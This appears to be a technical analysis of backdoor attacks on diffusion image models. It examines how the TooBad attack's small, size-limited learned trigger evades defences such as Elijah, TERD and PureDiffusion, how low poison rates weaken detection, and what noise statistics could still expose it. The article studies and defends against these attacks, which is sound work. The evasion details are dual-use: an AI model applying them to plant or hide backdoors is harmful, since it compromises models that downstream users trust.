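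The comparison may overstate the benefit of a better pattern. The search has no size limit, so the new trigger could be larger as well as better shaped, and a larger shift is easier for the network to detect. Scaling the original trigger to the same size would be a fair control. Truong and Le also argue that the distorted pattern is harder for people to notice, but a program would detect a larger shift in the noise more easily.

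The result is also awkward for defenders because a published inversion method can help anyone who downloads a backdoored model to activate the backdoor, even if they never knew the original trigger.

### Tests of learned triggers

In the TooBad paper, Truong and Le ran Elijah, TERD and PureDiffusion against TooBad and two other attacks. They also tested TooBad without its limit on the size of each value, and without the rule that only a fifth of the values may change. Each cell gives the accuracy, then the true positive rate (the share of backdoored models detected).

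| Attack | Elijah | TERD | PureDiffusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| VillanDiffusion | 32% / 15% | 91% / 86% | 100% / 100% |
| UIBDiffusion | 0% / 0% | 0% / 0% | 0% / 0% |
| TooBad, no size limit | 28% / 10% | 85% / 77% | 100% / 100% |
| TooBad, any number of values | 13% / 3% | 18% / 12% | 20% / 14% |
| TooBad | 0% / 0% | 0% / 0% | 0% / 0% |

The size limit matters most. Without it, PureDiffusion detected every model, so optimising a trigger doesn't by itself hide it from a defender. The PureDiffusion result is more credible than the other two in one respect, because the testers had designed that defence and knew how to use it.

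#### Accuracy of zero

The accuracies of 0% are hard to interpret. A defence that misses every backdoored model but recognises every clean one has an accuracy of 33% if a third of the models are clean, as in the PureDiffusion tests. An accuracy of 0% means that the defence also called every clean model backdoored, so reversing its verdicts would give a perfect detector.

The VillanDiffusion test must have included clean models, because its accuracy and true positive rate differ. If these rows of the table covered only backdoored models, the two numbers would be the same and the zeros would make sense.

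The intermediate rows raise the same problem. If half the test models were clean, TERD's results would mean that it recognised 95% of the clean models in the VillanDiffusion test, 23% in the test of TooBad with any number of values, and none in the final test. Clean models contain no trigger, so changing the attack shouldn't affect how a defence with a fixed threshold classifies them. The table supports the claim that the defences missed TooBad, but it isn't reliable evidence about false alarms.

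#### The distance to the true trigger

Truong and Le also report how far the recovered triggers were from the real one. For TooBad, the distances were 41.0 for Elijah, 40.2 for TERD and 41.2 for PureDiffusion. The published limits of 0.15 on each of 614 values keep the real trigger's size to at most 3.7. The paper does not give this figure or the comparison that follows. If the size and the distances use the same scale, all three defences ended more than ten times as far from the real trigger as a blank pattern would be.

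A pattern at a distance of 40 from a trigger of size 3.7 must have a size of at least 36. This is hard to reconcile with TERD's result of 0%. According to Mo and colleagues, the search on a clean model ends near zero, so a pattern of size 36 should look highly suspicious even if it does not resemble the real trigger. Either the search also produced large patterns on the clean models in this test, or the distances use a different scale from the published limits.

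The starting point of the search may explain part of the failure. PureDiffusion starts from random noise, which has a typical size of √3072 ≈ 55 for a CIFAR-10 image, so a trigger of size 3.7 is very close to the origin by comparison. TERD's second term also pushes the search towards larger patterns. Both choices suit visible triggers and make faint ones harder to find. A defender could test more fairly whether learned triggers resist inversion by starting from zero and imposing the attacker's own limits.

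Distance from the attacker's trigger is also an imperfect measure of success, because a defender can use any pattern that activates the backdoor. In PureDiffusion's tests, the loss with the higher ASR produced patterns an average of 29.8 from the originals, compared with 19.3 for the other loss.

### Invisible does not mean undetectable

TooBad's trigger changes each value of the noise by at most 0.15 standard deviations. No person could see this, and no program could detect it from one value alone. But a defender who knew the trigger could combine the evidence from all 614 values. They would multiply the noise by the trigger, value by value, add up the results, and divide by the trigger's size:

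z = (noise · δ) / ‖δ‖.

For ordinary noise, z has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. For triggered noise, the mean rises to ‖δ‖, which is up to 3.7 standard deviations. At the largest shift, a defender who set the threshold halfway between the two means would misclassify about 3% of each kind.

TERD's input test is essentially this calculation, using the recovered trigger instead of the real one. It fails on learned triggers because the search hasn't found the right pattern. The signal must still be in the input, because it determines when the backdoored model produces the target.

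An attacker could shrink the trigger further, but the backdoored model would then also detect it less reliably. When Mo and colleagues scaled the triggers of existing attacks down to a tenth of their original strength, TERD began to miss models backdoored by TrojDiff. By then, the overlap between ordinary and triggered noise had damaged the models' normal output, which a user could notice without any defence.

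However, TERD's tests don't cover the low poison rates at which TooBad works. Mo and colleagues detected every backdoor at rates between 2% and 20%, but didn't test lower rates because they expected attacks to fail there. In their PureDiffusion tests, Truong and Le found that both Elijah and TERD had more trouble recovering triggers at low rates, so poisoning fewer examples may also make a backdoor harder to detect.

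### Inspecting the noise and the steps

A service that accepts starting noise from outside can check the noise without examining the model. According to Jiang and colleagues, DisDet, a defence from 2024, does this by analysing the noise's distribution to separate poisoned noise from ordinary Gaussian noise. Another defence, UFID, examines how much the output changes after a slight change to the input.

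In the PureDiffusion paper, Truong and Le criticise both methods for needing a set of candidate triggers. This objection is fair if the defender wants to examine a downloaded model before using it, but it matters less for a running service, where every incoming noise sample is a candidate.

A single sample gives little evidence of a faint trigger if the defender doesn't know the trigger. One simple check, not necessarily the one DisDet uses, sums the squares of all the noise values. For ordinary CIFAR-10 noise, the total is about 3,072, with a standard deviation of 78. A patch that raises 588 values by 1 adds 588 on average, or 7.5 standard deviations, so it is easy to detect. TooBad's trigger adds at most 14, less than a fifth of a standard deviation.

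Repeated use makes a fixed trigger easier to detect. If an attacker sends 25 different noise samples with the same trigger, the service can average them, which partly cancels the random noise but leaves the trigger unchanged. Once the service rescales the average to normal strength, the trigger adds as much as 345 to the sum of squares, or about 4.4 standard deviations. The service would then detect it without knowing the pattern. This check would miss a trigger that varies from sample to sample, or an attacker who needs only a few images.

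Two defences from 2026, *Backdoor Sentinel* and STEDiff, examine the model's behaviour across the sampling steps. This could help against learned triggers, because an attack that uses VillanDiffusion's training loss has to remove the trigger gradually, however faint it is. However, a defender who watches only ordinary generation will not see the backdoor's effect unless training has also changed how the model handles clean noise.

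Truong and Le's published comparison for TooBad does not include DisDet, *Backdoor Sentinel*, STEDiff or Diff-Cleanse. Diff-Cleanse would be an especially useful test because it assumes only that the images become alike, whatever the trigger's size or schedule, and TooBad's images must become alike for the attack to work.
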